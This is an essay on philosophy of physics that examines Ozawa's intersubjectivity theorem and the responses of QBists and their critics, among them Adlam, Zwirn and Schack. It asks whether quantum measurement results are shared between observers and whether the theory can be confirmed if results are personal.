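The physicist Masanao Ozawa argued that quantum mechanics itself makes results common property. Ozawa (2019) considered two distant observers who measure the same quantity on the same system at the same time. They might always get the same result, or they might get results that have the same probabilities but are otherwise unrelated. He proved that only the first can happen, provided that the measurements satisfy two conditions:

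- Locality: the operators for the two observers' meters commute, so the measurements do not interfere with each other and there is a joint probability for the two results.
- Accuracy, which Ozawa calls probability reproducibility: for every possible state of the system, each meter shows each result with the probability that the Born rule gives for a direct measurement of the quantity.

The two results are then the same with probability 1. This is surprising at first, since two fair coins have the same probabilities and match only half the time. Schack gives a short proof that explains the difference, and the version for a qubit is simple. Suppose that the particle is in |0⟩. A direct 0/1 measurement would certainly give 0, so both accurate meters must certainly show 0. If the particle is in |1⟩, both must show 1. Quantum evolution is linear, so for a particle in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ the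 particle and the two meters must end in the state

α|s₀⟩|0⟩|0⟩ + β|s₁⟩|1⟩|1⟩

where |s₀⟩ and |s₁⟩ are the states in which the interaction leaves the particle, and the other entries are the meters. No term has the meters showing different results. Two coins could imitate the meters for a particle in |+⟩, but not for a particle in |0⟩, and the accuracy condition covers every state.

The theorem does not extend to inaccurate measurements. If each meter shows the wrong value one time in ten, independently of the other, the two meters still have the same outcome probabilities for every state, but their readings match only 82 per cent of the time.

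Khrennikov (2023), in *Ozawa's Intersubjectivity Theorem as objection to QBism individual agent perspective*, presented the theorem as a refutation of QBism. He argued that if two observers who measure accurately must get the same result, it is unnatural to call that result a personal experience. He proposed that QBists replace their individual agents with a "universal agent" who can make accurate measurements. The only personal element left would come from noise, which affects observers with imperfect instruments differently.

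### Whose probability is it?

The QBist replies concern whose probability is meant by "with probability 1", a question Stacey (2023) raises in *Whose Probabilities?*. For a QBist, the theorem's inputs and any probability an agent derives from them are that agent's own judgments. An agent whose beliefs meet Ozawa's conditions should be certain that two of her own actions will have matching results, but an agent with other beliefs need not be. In Stacey's view, the equations are about two people's experiences only if someone adds that interpretation.

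Stacey also rejects the special status that Khrennikov gives to accurate measurements. Calling other measurements noisy suggests that a value existed before the instrument measured it, and QBists deny this.

Schack also argues that QBism is compatible with the mathematics of the theorem, but not with the extra assumption Ozawa and Khrennikov need, that the two meters represent two observers. He adds that even one agent doesn't always expect the same result twice. A device may accurately measure a particle's spin as 0 or 1 but flip the spin in the process, so that a second measurement gives the opposite result.

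*On probabilities in quantum mechanics* (2024) agrees with Khrennikov about the extra assumption. Its author regards quantum probabilities as descriptions of the world and sees no difficulty in imagining two observers who measure the same system. This is the natural interpretation for anyone who does not already accept QBism, but it is still an interpretation. The final state in the proof has the same form as Wigner's |Φ⟩, with a second friend added. If Wigner uses the theorem, he can conclude that he will hear the same answer from both friends. The theorem does not settle what each friend experienced, so it cannot refute a different view of those experiences.

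Khrennikov has conceded part of this, granting in *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2024) that the single-agent reading is consistent with the QBists' general outlook. He now also uses the theorem to support relational quantum mechanics, Carlo Rovelli's interpretation in which results are relative to physical systems of any kind. A recent version of that interpretation includes a postulate that if two observers measure a system in the same basis and one then checks the other's record, the two values agree. But in *QBism versus Ozawa's Intersubjectivity Theorem?* (2024), Khrennikov still describes the theorem as in "direct contradiction" with personal results. Ozawa, in *Intersubjectivity and value reproducibility of outcomes of quantum measurements* (2025), likewise maintains that his analysis defeats the view that a result has only a personal meaning.

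### When Alice should expect Bob to agree

Schack accepts that refuting Khrennikov does not explain why people's reports usually match. He treats agreement as a goal agents can aim for, and adapts Ozawa's accuracy condition to specify when an agent should expect it. Alice makes a 0/1 measurement that leaves the particle in the state matching her result, and Bob then measures the same particle. Suppose that, for every state she might assign to the particle, her probability that Bob will report 0 equals the Born rule probability that she would get 0 herself, and likewise for 1. If she gets 0, she assigns |0⟩, and the condition then makes her certain that Bob will report 0.

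The condition already includes most of the conclusion drawn from it. Schack recognizes this when he calls it the end point of Alice's analysis, not its starting point. Before she can adopt it, she has to talk to Bob, examine his device, ask which states and operators he has assigned, and judge how good an experimenter he is. If she thinks he is incompetent, she should not expect agreement.

Suppose one observer trusts another and gets 0, although he was certain of 1. She expects him to report that he also got 0 and so lost his bet. If he reports 1 instead, something she thought impossible has happened, and she must revise some of her beliefs. QBists recognize no real result apart from what each agent gets, so she has not discovered that one of them got the wrong result.

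Zwirn (2024), in *Is Intersubjectivity Proven?*, agrees with Stacey and Schack that Khrennikov's proof fails. In his view, Ozawa only restated the familiar correlations of entangled particles, using two meters instead of two particles. The theorem shows that observers share results if one already assumes that quantum states describe a reality they share. Zwirn also rejects Ozawa's conclusion that an accurate measurement reveals a pre-existing value, because it repeats Einstein's argument from certainty and leads back to the local hidden variables that Bell's theorem excludes.

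Zwirn is dissatisfied with Schack's account of agreement. He separates two claims that QBists make together. The first is that quantum mechanics is only a tool for placing bets, which somebody could also say of Newton's mechanics while still believing in ordinary shared facts. The second is that an agent's action creates a result that belongs to her alone. Zwirn thinks QBists have not faced what follows from this second claim, because they apply it strictly to particles but slip back into ordinary realism when they discuss conversation. He cites Mermin's remark that people can reach a common understanding of the world through language. He also contrasts Schack's statement that Alice, at work in a laboratory, will not assign quantum states to her colleagues with his statement that Bob's answers do not exist until she asks for them. Zwirn accepts the second statement and warns against reading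 too much into the first. In his view, even if Alice assigns Bob no state, asking him a question is the same kind of act as measuring a particle. What she hears is her own new experience, and she has no reason to assume that it matches his.

Zwirn's alternative is Convivial Solipsism, in which a measurement is an observer's perception of one component of an entangled state, and all her later perceptions are consistent with it. If Alice and Bob have made the same measurement, Alice will always hear Bob report a result that agrees with hers, though he may have seen a different one. QBism has no such rule, so it does not guarantee even that the reports Alice hears will agree with her results.

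QBists can reply that they never claimed to guarantee that two observers share a result. *French on London and Bauer, and QBism* (2025) defends them against the philosopher Steven French, who thinks that treating instruments as extensions of the agent threatens to make QBism solipsistic. It argues that avoiding solipsism does not require a standpoint outside the relation between observer and object. It also counts the extended Wigner's friend theorems in QBism's favour, because they cause trouble for accounts of agreement that rely on shared facts. A QBist can also say, as Mermin does, that Alice infers what Bob saw from what he says, and accept that she may be wrong. But QBism makes this inference hard for her to express. She can settle a bet on what Bob will report, but not one on whether his report matches his experience, because she never has his experience.

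### Who could compare the results?

In 2026 Zwirn returned to the assumption behind such inferences, which he calls Tracking, a term from Schmid and colleagues. It holds that when Alice asks Charlie what result he got, the answer she hears is the result he actually got. This is so natural to assume that people who say results are personal often do so without noticing, and Zwirn argues that this brings shared facts back in.

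Suppose Tracking fails, so that Charlie sees 0 but Alice hears him say "1". Nobody can notice the mismatch, because Alice has only the answer she heard and Charlie has only the result he saw. We can describe it only at what Zwirn calls the meta-level, a way of talking about the theory that does not correspond to anyone's point of view. Some physicists conclude that talk of a mismatch makes no sense, and that Alice may therefore accept Charlie's answer as the result he saw. Zwirn objects that being unable to say two results differ is no reason to think they are the same.

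Physicists disagree about whether the theorem of Bong and colleagues needs Tracking. Its proof uses the rule that Bob never gets − if Charlie got 0, but Alice can check only that Bob never gets − if she hears Charlie say "0". The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam holds that only Tracking connects these two rules. Schmid and colleagues reply that quantum mechanics directly predicts the rule about Charlie's own result, so one cannot escape the theorem by denying Tracking. Zwirn leaves the question open, because he rejects both Tracking and the assumption that a result is a fact for everybody.

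QBists could accept Tracking, but then Charlie's result would be personal only until Alice asked him about it, after which they would share it. Once people had talked to one another, they could again use results to decide between |0⟩ and |1⟩, which would restore much of what QBists meant to deny. Accepting Tracking might also make their view inconsistent. According to Zwirn, Tim Riedel has shown that a slightly altered version of the theorem applies to any view that accepts Tracking and also treats it as an absolute fact that Charlie's result, for Charlie, was 0. Zwirn thinks that the QBists' own principles require them to reject Tracking, and that they have often been reluctant to say so. Adlam agrees that views like theirs have this consequence, and she regards it as a reason to reject those views, because scientists rely on one another's reports to confirm their theories.

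## Can quantum mechanics be confirmed without shared results?

Most physicists who believe quantum mechanics have tested very little of it themselves. Theorists may never run an experiment, and even an experimenter who has run hundreds relies on others' reports that the theory has worked for a century in laboratories around the world and that her own results were not a fluke. Adlam (2023), in *Does Science need Intersubjectivity?*, argues that anyone who regards measurement results as personal cannot justifiably rely on this evidence. Such a view would then defeat itself, since people accept an interpretation of quantum mechanics only because they believe the theory, and they cannot rationally accept one that takes away their reasons for believing it.

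The world might be just as QBists describe it, but she thinks quantum mechanics could not give anyone a reason to believe that. She does not claim to show that results are shared, and she is not asking whether experiments favour one interpretation over another.

She argues against a family of views she calls orthodox interpretations. People who hold them agree that each measurement has a single result for each observer, and that the Born rule gives its probability. They think quantum mechanics applies to everything and needs no additions, such as hidden variables or a physical collapse. They also deny that it describes a reality independent of observers. She counts QBism among these views, along with several views descended from Bohr's and some versions of Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics.

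### Three results and two principles

Suppose Alice makes the 0/1 measurement on a particle and sees a result. Bob then makes the same measurement on the particle and also asks Alice what she saw. There are now three results: what Alice saw, what Bob hears her say, and what Bob finds in the particle. Adlam takes two principles about them from the debate over relational quantum mechanics:

- Shared facts: when Bob checks Alice's record, what he finds is what Alice saw.
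- Internally consistent descriptions: what Bob finds in Alice's record matches what he finds in the particle.

The first principle, which is close to the assumption Zwirn calls Tracking, links Bob's experience to Alice's. The second links two of Bob's own experiences, so it can hold when the first fails.

| Alice saw | Bob hears her say | Bob finds | Shared facts | Internally consistent descriptions |
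|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "0" | 0 | Holds | Holds |
| 0 | "1" | 1 | Fails | Holds |
| 0 | "0" | 1 | Holds | Fails |
| 0 | "1" | 0 | Fails | Fails |

In the last two cases Bob would notice that something was wrong. In the second case nobody would.

The second principle follows from ordinary quantum mechanics. If the particle began in |+⟩, Bob treats Alice and the particle as one system after her measurement and assigns it an entangled state of the same form as Wigner's |Φ⟩. Neither term contains a mismatch, so he is certain that her answer will agree with what he finds. But the state covers only results that Bob could get, not what Alice saw.

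Adlam argues that holders of orthodox interpretations therefore cannot say that shared facts hold reliably. Her argument has five premises:

1. There are no observer-independent facts about anything that quantum mechanics can describe.
2. Quantum mechanics can describe everything, including detectors, notebooks and conversations, so there are no such facts about these either.
3. If Alice and Bob have no common fact to detect, their results will match reliably only if something else coordinates them.
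4. The equations of quantum mechanics contain nothing that could do this, since they do not even pick out one result for a single observer.
5. Holders of these interpretations add nothing to the equations.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook because people tend to picture Alice's measurement as a collapse. If the state really jumped to |0⟩ when she looked, Bob would find 0 afterwards. People who believe in many worlds explain the agreement differently, since observers in the same branch always agree. People who hold orthodox interpretations have given up both explanations, and Adlam suspects that those who still expect Alice and Bob to agree are relying on the picture of collapse without admitting it.

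Healey holds that the theorems against shared results concern experiments nobody will ever perform, so they give no reason to doubt ordinary reports. Adlam replies that this reverses the burden of proof, because if nothing coordinates different observers' results, one cannot assume that they agree in the cases no theorem covers.

The premises imply that agreement between Alice and Bob would have no explanation, but they don't imply that the two disagree. Adlam sometimes writes as if disagreement would be widespread, but she also says that nobody can assign it a probability.

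The first premise also fits QBism badly, because QBists hold that quantum mechanics does not describe events at all, which leaves open what facts there are. They have the same gap, but for a different reason.

### Why asking Alice does not help

Bob could ask Alice what she saw, but Adlam, like Zwirn, treats his question as another measurement. If Alice saw 0 and Bob found 1, the second principle implies that he will hear her say "1", while she takes herself to have said "0". A third person who questions them both will also hear matching answers. Defenders of relational quantum mechanics had offered this principle to solve the problem of agreement, but Adlam thinks it causes the problem because it makes every mismatch undetectable.

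QBists cannot guarantee even the second principle. A QBist who assigns the entangled state above is certain that Alice's answer will match his own result, but he also holds that the two could differ despite his certainty. He also cannot derive shared facts from coherence, which governs one person's beliefs and does not connect them with anyone else's experiences. Schack's condition for expecting agreement doesn't establish shared facts either, because it specifies only when an agent should expect to hear a matching report.

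Some defenders of QBism reply that Alice's and Bob's words can enter each other's experience, so people gradually build a common reality by talking. Adlam answers that this would make speech an exception among physical events. If people always heard each other correctly but could see different readings on the same dial, colleagues looking at one instrument would often report different numbers, and they don't. So speech and instrument readings must be either both shared or both personal.

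### What one person's results can support

A result can confirm a theory only if it changes somebody's probabilities for things beyond the result itself. QBists recommend quantum mechanics to every agent, so Adlam takes the hypothesis being tested to be that the experiences of many observers all show the regularities that quantum mechanics predicts. She then asks what Bob can learn from his results about the other observers' experiences.

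On the simplest account of learning from evidence, Bob eliminates every possibility that his result rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. If results are personal, he learns only that a certain result occurred for him, so he can eliminate only descriptions of the world as it is for him. Other people's reports do not help, because he receives them as further results of his own.

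David Lewis developed a more refined account for beliefs about one's own place in the world. It uses centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one perspective marked as one's own. When Bob rules out some centred worlds, his probabilities for whole worlds can change, and with them his probabilities for what other people experience, depending on his prior. Suppose there are only two people, and each one's results over a lifetime either fit quantum mechanics or do not. Bob starts with one of two priors and then learns that his own results fit.

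| Whose results fit | Independent prior | After Bob's results fit | Linked prior | After Bob's results fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Only Bob's | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/5 |
| Only Alice's | 1/4 | 0 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 2/5 | 0 |

Under both priors, Bob starts with a probability of ½ that Alice's results fit quantum mechanics. With the independent prior it stays at ½ whatever he observes, and with the linked prior it rises to ⅘. He needs the linked prior for his results to support quantum mechanics as a theory for anyone else, but Adlam holds that he cannot have it. A real link between their perspectives would be a fact about the world that belongs to neither of them and that Bob could know, and holders of orthodox interpretations say there are no such facts.

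A QBist can reasonably reply that priors are beliefs, and that de Finetti never asked an agent to justify them with facts. Bob may believe that Alice's experiences resemble his own, just as he may judge the particles from a source exchangeable. His belief is about another person, and QBists have always said that other people are part of the external world.

A physicist who judges particles exchangeable can later find a pattern in the data that counts against her judgment, such as results that alternate perfectly. Adlam similarly argues that although nobody can prove that regularities persist through time, scientists can investigate which ones do, under what conditions they break down, and what causes them. Bob cannot test his assumption about Alice in these ways, because he has never had access to any perspective but his own.

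Adlam argues that saying Bob is nothing special doesn't support the assumption, because this would be equally true if everyone had identical experiences or if everyone's experiences were random. QBists want something in between, where people's results may differ but their statistics all obey the Born rule, and she sees no reason to prefer that case. It is also unclear who belongs to the network. If an observer exists only as part of somebody else's perspective, there is nowhere to start listing observers, and without a list it is hard to say what "most perspectives" are like. QBists can avoid this problem about the network because they believe in other people without deriving them from anyone's perspective.

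Classical physicists don't have direct access to other people's experiences either. Adlam thinks this is harmless in classical physics because the theory is about things like planets and pendulums, and a physicist needs to assume only that her own experiences tell her about those. It becomes a problem when the theory itself is about people's experiences.

### Can an agent rely on her own records?

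Bob could instead use his own results and his memories of what people told him to confirm quantum mechanics only as a guide to his own experiences. Adlam's second argument is that even this weaker kind of confirmation requires an observer who persists over time. Much of the evidence for quantum mechanics comes from frequencies over many trials. For example, a single dot on a screen reveals almost nothing about interference, which shows up in the pattern of thousands of dots. If results are relative to an observer, and the Bob who reads the notebook is not the same observer as the Bob who wrote it, the entries may not match what the earlier Bob saw.

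Adlam finds it hard to say what would make Bob the same observer over time. The cells in his body change, and one can imagine somebody slowly taking him apart and reassembling him elsewhere. Physicists can ordinarily ignore such puzzles, but people who make observers central to a physical theory need to explain what an observer is. QBists define a user of quantum mechanics partly by coherence, which applies to the beliefs an agent holds at one time and does not tie them to the beliefs she held last week. Adlam also cites a theorem about Wigner's friend, according to which the friend's perceptions before and after Wigner's experiment have no joint probabilities. The only ways to avoid this conclusion are to deny that quantum mechanics is universal or to drop a technical assumption about how those probabilities depend on the particle's initial state.

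Suppose that consulting a notebook is itself a measurement. An agent who counts 900 zeros among 1,000 entries has made one measurement today, on the notebook. To treat the count as evidence about the particles, she must assume that the frequencies in the notebook resemble those that occurred when somebody made the entries. Her only ground for assuming this is quantum mechanics, the theory she was trying to confirm. She cannot build up a series of such readings either, because she has yesterday's reading only as part of what she remembers today. If memory instead gives direct access to the past without any measurement, then quantum mechanics has no bearing on what people remember, and memories that fit the theory are no evidence for it.

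Although all scientists rely on memory, Adlam argues that they do not all face this problem, because most of them assume, before they adopt any theory, that a stable public world caused their records. Evidence could count against that assumption, since somebody's memories might show a past so chaotic that no thinking being could have arisen in it. She follows the philosopher Clark Glymour, who held that a procedure tests a hypothesis only if it could produce evidence against it. No memories could count against the assumption that notebook frequencies resemble the original ones, whatever else may differ, because countless different pasts could share the frequencies of even the most chaotic memories.

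Some evidence for quantum mechanics, such as the stability of matter, is visible at a single moment. But other theories might explain that too, and only an observer for whom matter was stable, at least briefly, could think about the question.

The second argument seems less damaging to QBists than the first. Their definition of probability involves an agent who buys a ticket now and collects a dollar later, so they presuppose a lasting agent before they introduce quantum mechanics. They have not derived such an agent from their theory, but neither has anyone else. They also do not claim that quantum mechanics describes the agent who uses it, since no agent can assign a state to herself. They may therefore trust their notebooks for the same everyday reasons as other people. The theorem about Wigner's friend concerns someone on whom an outsider performs an interference experiment, and nobody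 has been in that position.

Trusting Alice's report is also an everyday habit, and a QBist might defend it in the same way. But QBists claim that Alice's results are hers alone, which seems to remove the everyday explanation of why her report matches what Bob sees. They make no similar claim about an agent and her own past.

### Does QBism fall within the argument's scope?

Adlam argues against only two positions: that there is no observer-independent reality, and that there is one but nobody can describe it, even in principle. She does not object to the view that quantum mechanics is a set of rules for prediction and that a description of the underlying reality may come later. Her arguments do not apply to any QBists who think that reality can be described, though she would ask why they stop at QBism. She expects few QBists to think this because, in her view, they must hold that the underlying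 reality cannot be described. Otherwise QBism would be a hidden-variable theory whose details nobody had yet worked out.

Judging by their statements, the argument does not apply to Fuchs and Stacey, because they treat reality as something that can be described. They call QBism a project and reject the rumour that it makes no claims about what exists. They think the world might never have produced any agents, and they want an account of something like quantum measurement that happens everywhere, with or without people. They call the search for why the quantum formalism has its form "the first step toward saying something precise about this kind of reality".

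But they hope to describe the general character of the world, while Adlam's argument concerns whatever would make Bob's result match Alice's. The same paper offers no prospect of describing that later, since it holds that nature acts freely, "without a mechanism underneath". They also treat the personal character of results as a lasting lesson of quantum mechanics, whereas the version of QBism that Adlam exempts is a stopgap. So the description of reality they leave room for would not include the part needed to answer her.

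Adlam's argument more clearly covers the position of some other sympathizers. In *What is Physics For?*, Frank, Pienaar and colleagues (2026) write that quantum mechanics gives insight into the world in its relationship to agency, and that the idea of the world "in itself" is incomprehensible in QBism. They do not think this makes knowledge impossible, because they reject the ideal of knowledge that Adlam's argument starts from. In their view, classical physicists never had access to a world apart from all observers either, but found it easier to ignore this.

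### Can a norm for betting be confirmed?

QBists treat the Born rule as advice on how to bet. Evidence can show that a description is false, but it is less clear how it could count for or against advice. Berghofer (2024) argues in *Quantum Probabilities Are Objective Degrees of Epistemic Justification* that if quantum mechanics implies only that an agent is convinced she will get 0, and she gets 1, nothing is wrong with quantum mechanics. If the theory instead implied that she should expect 0, and she got something else in 90 per cent of such cases, she would have reason to look for a more reliable guide. In his view QBists cannot say this, because they deny that quantum mechanics implies anything about what an agent should believe. Fuchs and Schack now hold that an agent who checks her probabilities against the Born rule learns only whether they are consistent.

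Adlam argues that QBists still need confirmation. Fuchs would like to derive as much of quantum mechanics as possible from principles about information, but such principles are not true by definition, so someone has to find out whether they hold in our world. If the rule QBists recommend had nothing to do with evidence, it would be an astonishing coincidence that evidence led physicists to it. QBists agree that their norm has an empirical basis.

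An agent can in fact test it, with the help of the reference measurement described earlier. Suppose a physicist prepares qubits by the same procedure each time and collects three series of a thousand runs:

- In the first series she makes the reference measurement and gets R₁ about 500 times and each of the other three results about 167 times.
- In the second she makes the reference measurement and then the 0/1 measurement. She always gets 0 after R₁, and gets 0 a third of the time after each of the others.
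- In the third she skips the reference measurement and makes only the 0/1 measurement.

If she judges each series exchangeable and began with an open mind, her probabilities will approach the frequencies. The Born rule then requires her to give 0 a probability close to 1 in the third series. Someone who thinks it makes no difference whether anybody performs the reference measurement will give 0 a probability of ⅔. If 0 came up in about 667 of the 1,000 runs, the physicist could not keep both the Born rule and her habit of learning from frequencies. If 0 came up nearly every time, as quantum mechanics would lead her to expect, she would have done much better than the person who bet at ⅔. The claim that people who follow the Born rule win more of these bets is true or false, and an agent can raise or lower her probability for it without supposing that any quantum state is correct.

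This test assumes that the series are exchangeable, so an agent who gets a bad result can always reject that assumption instead of the Born rule. The test also depends on her own records, and it shows only that the rule's advice has been good for her.

Berghofer's remedy, in *On the Relationship between Epistemology and Science*, is to treat quantum probabilities as objective degrees of justification. The agent would still choose her state by personal judgment, based on her experience, and the Born rule would then fix how strongly she is justified in expecting each result. This makes it easier to say that quantum mechanics was a bad guide. But as long as the choice of state is personal, an agent whose expectations fail can still attribute the failure to the state she chose. To test the Born rule, she would need a comparison like the one above, and a QBist can make that comparison just as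 well.

Adlam returned to the question in a 2025 book, *Saving Science from Quantum Mechanics*. According to French's (2026) review, *Emily Adlam, Saving Science from Quantum Mechanics*, Adlam distinguishes benign weirdness, which only offends our intuitions, from epistemic weirdness, which would make scientific methods unreliable if it were real. She argues that every known solution to the measurement problem leaves scientific knowledge more fragile than one would like, and she puts QBism among the worse cases. She reads one QBist statement as implying that people hold detailed quantum beliefs "for no reason at all".

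French thinks this is uncharitable. The statement was fifteen years old, and Adlam later quotes a recent one in which Fuchs says that agents should adopt quantum mechanics because of the peculiar uncertainties they find in the world. French is not a QBist and has written a chapter criticizing the view. His correction seems fair, since the three series above show how an agent's own experience could give her a reason to adopt quantum mechanics. But it does not address Adlam's further claim in the book that scientific knowledge belongs to a whole community, not to any individual.

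### Testimony as one more experience

Bob's evidence about a laboratory in Vienna has always consisted of what he reads and hears. QBists can keep all of this evidence and change only its interpretation. A hundred published reports are a hundred experiences for Bob, any of which could have gone against his expectations. He can bet on what the next report will contain, and if the Born rule guides him well, he has as much reason to trust it as any physicist who has learned about distant experiments from journals.

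According to Fuchs and Stacey, when Alice tells Bob about her experiment, she gives him a representation of her beliefs, not a fact or a proposition that is true or false. Bob combines it with his own beliefs before he replies.

The reply preserves the amount of evidence Bob has, but the theory he confirms with it is narrower than the one QBists recommend. Webster (2026), in *Mutual Recognition in the Philosophy of Physics*, quotes Fuchs's statement that quantum theory "is a single-user theory for each of us". Bob's experiences, including the reports he receives, support the claim that it is a good theory for one user. The words "for each of us" extend the claim to people whose experiences he never has.

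Adlam thinks that if Bob gives up this extension, he also loses his reason for regarding results as personal. That reason came from applying quantum mechanics to several observers at once, as in the Wigner's friend thought experiment. If he has confirmed the theory only for himself, he has no grounds for drawing conclusions about how other people's results relate to his.

A QBist could answer that the story of Wigner's friend doesn't require quantum mechanics to work as well for the friend as it does for Wigner. Wigner applies quantum mechanics to his friend as a system he may act on, and his own experience supports that use. He also believes that she is a person who has seen something. Together, these are enough to raise the question of how the state he assigns can be compatible with her result. This answer seems right, but it makes the QBist view of results depend on a belief about other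 people that comes from outside quantum mechanics.

### Agreement as an achievement

QBists may also deny that a theory ought to guarantee agreement. Fuchs and Stacey quote the writer Amanda Gefter: "Agreement is never guaranteed, but it can be enacted." On this view, Alice and Bob talk, adjust and try again until they can work together, rather than beginning with a common fact and then reporting it. The understanding they reach is real, although it may break down at any time.

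This is a plausible account of much scientific work, but it does not settle the case in the second row of the table, where Alice saw 0 and Bob heard "1". Their conversation goes smoothly despite the mismatch, so successful cooperation does not show that their results match. A pragmatist will ask what difference a mismatch makes if nobody can detect it. Adlam concedes that in a world of personal results it may well be meaningless to ask whether two people's results match. She thinks this makes matters worse, because scientists who use each other's data need the results to match.

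In *French on London and Bauer, and QBism*, the physicist Jacques Pienaar is more willing to allow shared results. He argues that some events can be shared even though others are private. If Wigner measured the same property as his friend, a QBist could consistently say that both results refer back to a single element of reality. Pienaar also points out that journal articles often give the quantum state of an apparatus without mentioning any agent. He regards such statements as the product of a long process in which many agents coordinated their personal state assignments.

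*What is Physics For?*, which Pienaar co-wrote, develops this into an account of objectivity. Frank and colleagues call something objective if it is the same for every member of a community of agents, and subjective if it may vary between members. By this definition, the Born rule is objective and quantum states are subjective. Results can be objective only if agents can share them, which the paper allows under certain conditions. One is that an agent should not be treating the other as a system in a superposition, as Wigner treats his friend.

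That condition is puzzling. For QBists, whether Wigner assigns his friend a superposition depends on his beliefs, and it would be strange if those beliefs determined whether the "0" he hears is what she saw. The condition makes better sense as a rule about when he should expect to share her result, but then he still has no assurance that they share it.

Frank and colleagues draw support from metrology, the science of measurement. Metrologists used to say that a measurement aims at the true value of a quantity. Since the 1990s, their international guides have increasingly treated a result as a probability distribution that expresses a warranted degree of belief. The guides have also replaced closeness to a hidden value with agreement among results from different instruments and methods. Metrologists can compare readings only with other readings, and this circularity has not stopped them from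 producing knowledge.

The parallel shows that scientists can do without true values. But when metrologists in two countries compare their instruments, they assume that both can read the same certificate, which is the assumption in dispute. French's review makes the comparison more pointed, because Adlam accepts similar circular reasoning in her book. She adopts the philosopher Hasok Chang's view that scientists start with rough assumptions about measurement and refine them as their results come to fit together. She thinks the measurement problem is a sign that this process has broken down.

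### Recognizing other agents

According to French's review, Adlam objects that QBists give no account of the physical interaction between agent and system. She admits that this objection would beg the question if someone could supply a different theory of knowledge that made sense of an agent-centred physics in a world of rocks and trees. French thinks that phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, already supplies such a theory.

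Webster's account of QBism starts from the rule that Wigner and his friend must each treat the other as a free agent. If Wigner interpreted quantum mechanics in a way that denied his friend's consciousness, he would allow others to deny his own. Being an agent in the QBist sense therefore partly means recognizing other agents. But Webster says that this is so far only a formal requirement, and that QBism's formal structure does not yet give reasons to reject solipsism.

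Webster draws on the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that sceptics about other minds misdescribe experience when they suppose that people know their own minds directly and must guess at everyone else's from outward behaviour. On his account, people know themselves largely through what they do in the world and meet others the same way, so a gesture or a remark is already part of another person's mental life, not a clue to something hidden. Webster adds an argument from Hegel, who held that a self-conscious being can be sure of itself only through the recognition of another. Recognition counts only when it comes from somebody independent, so a master gains nothing by forcing a servant to recognize him, and recognition has to be mutual.

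If Merleau-Ponty is right, Bob is already in contact with Alice when he hears her, and Adlam is wrong to start from the claim that he has only the words as they sound to him. His belief that Alice has experiences like his is then not an arbitrary addition to his prior. This is probably the best support available for the linked prior in the earlier table.

Recognition still falls short of what confirmation requires. It assures Bob that Alice is an independent person with a point of view, but not that the number he hears is the number she saw. Her independence is, if anything, a reason for him not to presume what she will say. In Berghofer's theory of knowledge, certain experiences justify beliefs by themselves, unless further experience counts against them. If this extends to hearing somebody report a result, Bob may believe Alice by default, without any guarantee from physics. The dispute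 then depends on whether QBism itself counts against this default. It might if it holds that Alice's result is not a fact for Bob, because that would remove the usual reason for thinking that her words and his own measurement have a common source. It would not if it is merely silent about how her experience relates to his.

### A postulate that links perspectives

Relational quantum mechanics faced the same objection, and Rovelli responded by adding a postulate called cross-perspective links. According to this postulate, if an observer, Alice, measures a variable of some system, and the physical record of it in her is not later destroyed, then anyone who measures that record will get Alice's result. This rules out the second and fourth rows of the table. Adlam, who worked out the postulate's consequences in a paper with Rovelli, agrees that it is exactly what relational quantum mechanics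 needs. She also says that the view is then no longer an orthodox interpretation, because Alice's result has become a fact that any observer can in principle discover.

The change suits relational quantum mechanics fairly well. Its supporters count every physical system as an observer and hold that information is always physical, so they can naturally say that other systems can access what Alice knows. But the change has a drawback even there, because, as French points out, such links would arise whenever any two systems interact, even two electrons that pass each other. A system's state can also be written in terms of many alternative sets of results, so Adlam accepts that the number of links would be "unimaginably vast", with a single definite link emerging only at larger scales. She would prefer to distinguish microscopic systems from observers like us, but that would revive the old problem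 of where quantum mechanics stops.

QBists could not adopt the postulate so easily. They define a result as an experience of an agent, and electrons are not agents, so QBism has no network of physical events for the links to connect. QBists might instead say that the external world somehow makes people's results agree, without saying more. Adlam thinks this is too little, because we would need to know when the agreement holds and when it fails, as it might in the extended versions of Wigner's friend. And if people's results agree most of the time, the obvious explanation is that Alice and Bob are detecting the same thing, which makes it hard to see why their results should still be called personal.

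If QBists adopted the postulate, they would lose their solution to Wigner's friend, which works only if the friend's result is not already a fact for Wigner. They would also have to reject a different assumption of the theorem of Bong and colleagues, most likely locality, which QBists are proud of having saved. Adlam would accept the loss: "We can do without locality if we have to", she writes, but not without the possibility of confirmation. She adds that physicists have built nonlocal theories that are compatible with relativity.

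It is less clear that QBists would have to give up their view of quantum states. Adlam says that if there were an observer-independent fact about which result occurred, there would also be a fact about which state was right. That follows only if facts about results determine states. Caves, Fuchs and Schack denied this in 2007, when they still wrote of two agents who start from the same facts. So even if Alice and Bob shared every result, QBists could deny that either of them had assigned the correct state.
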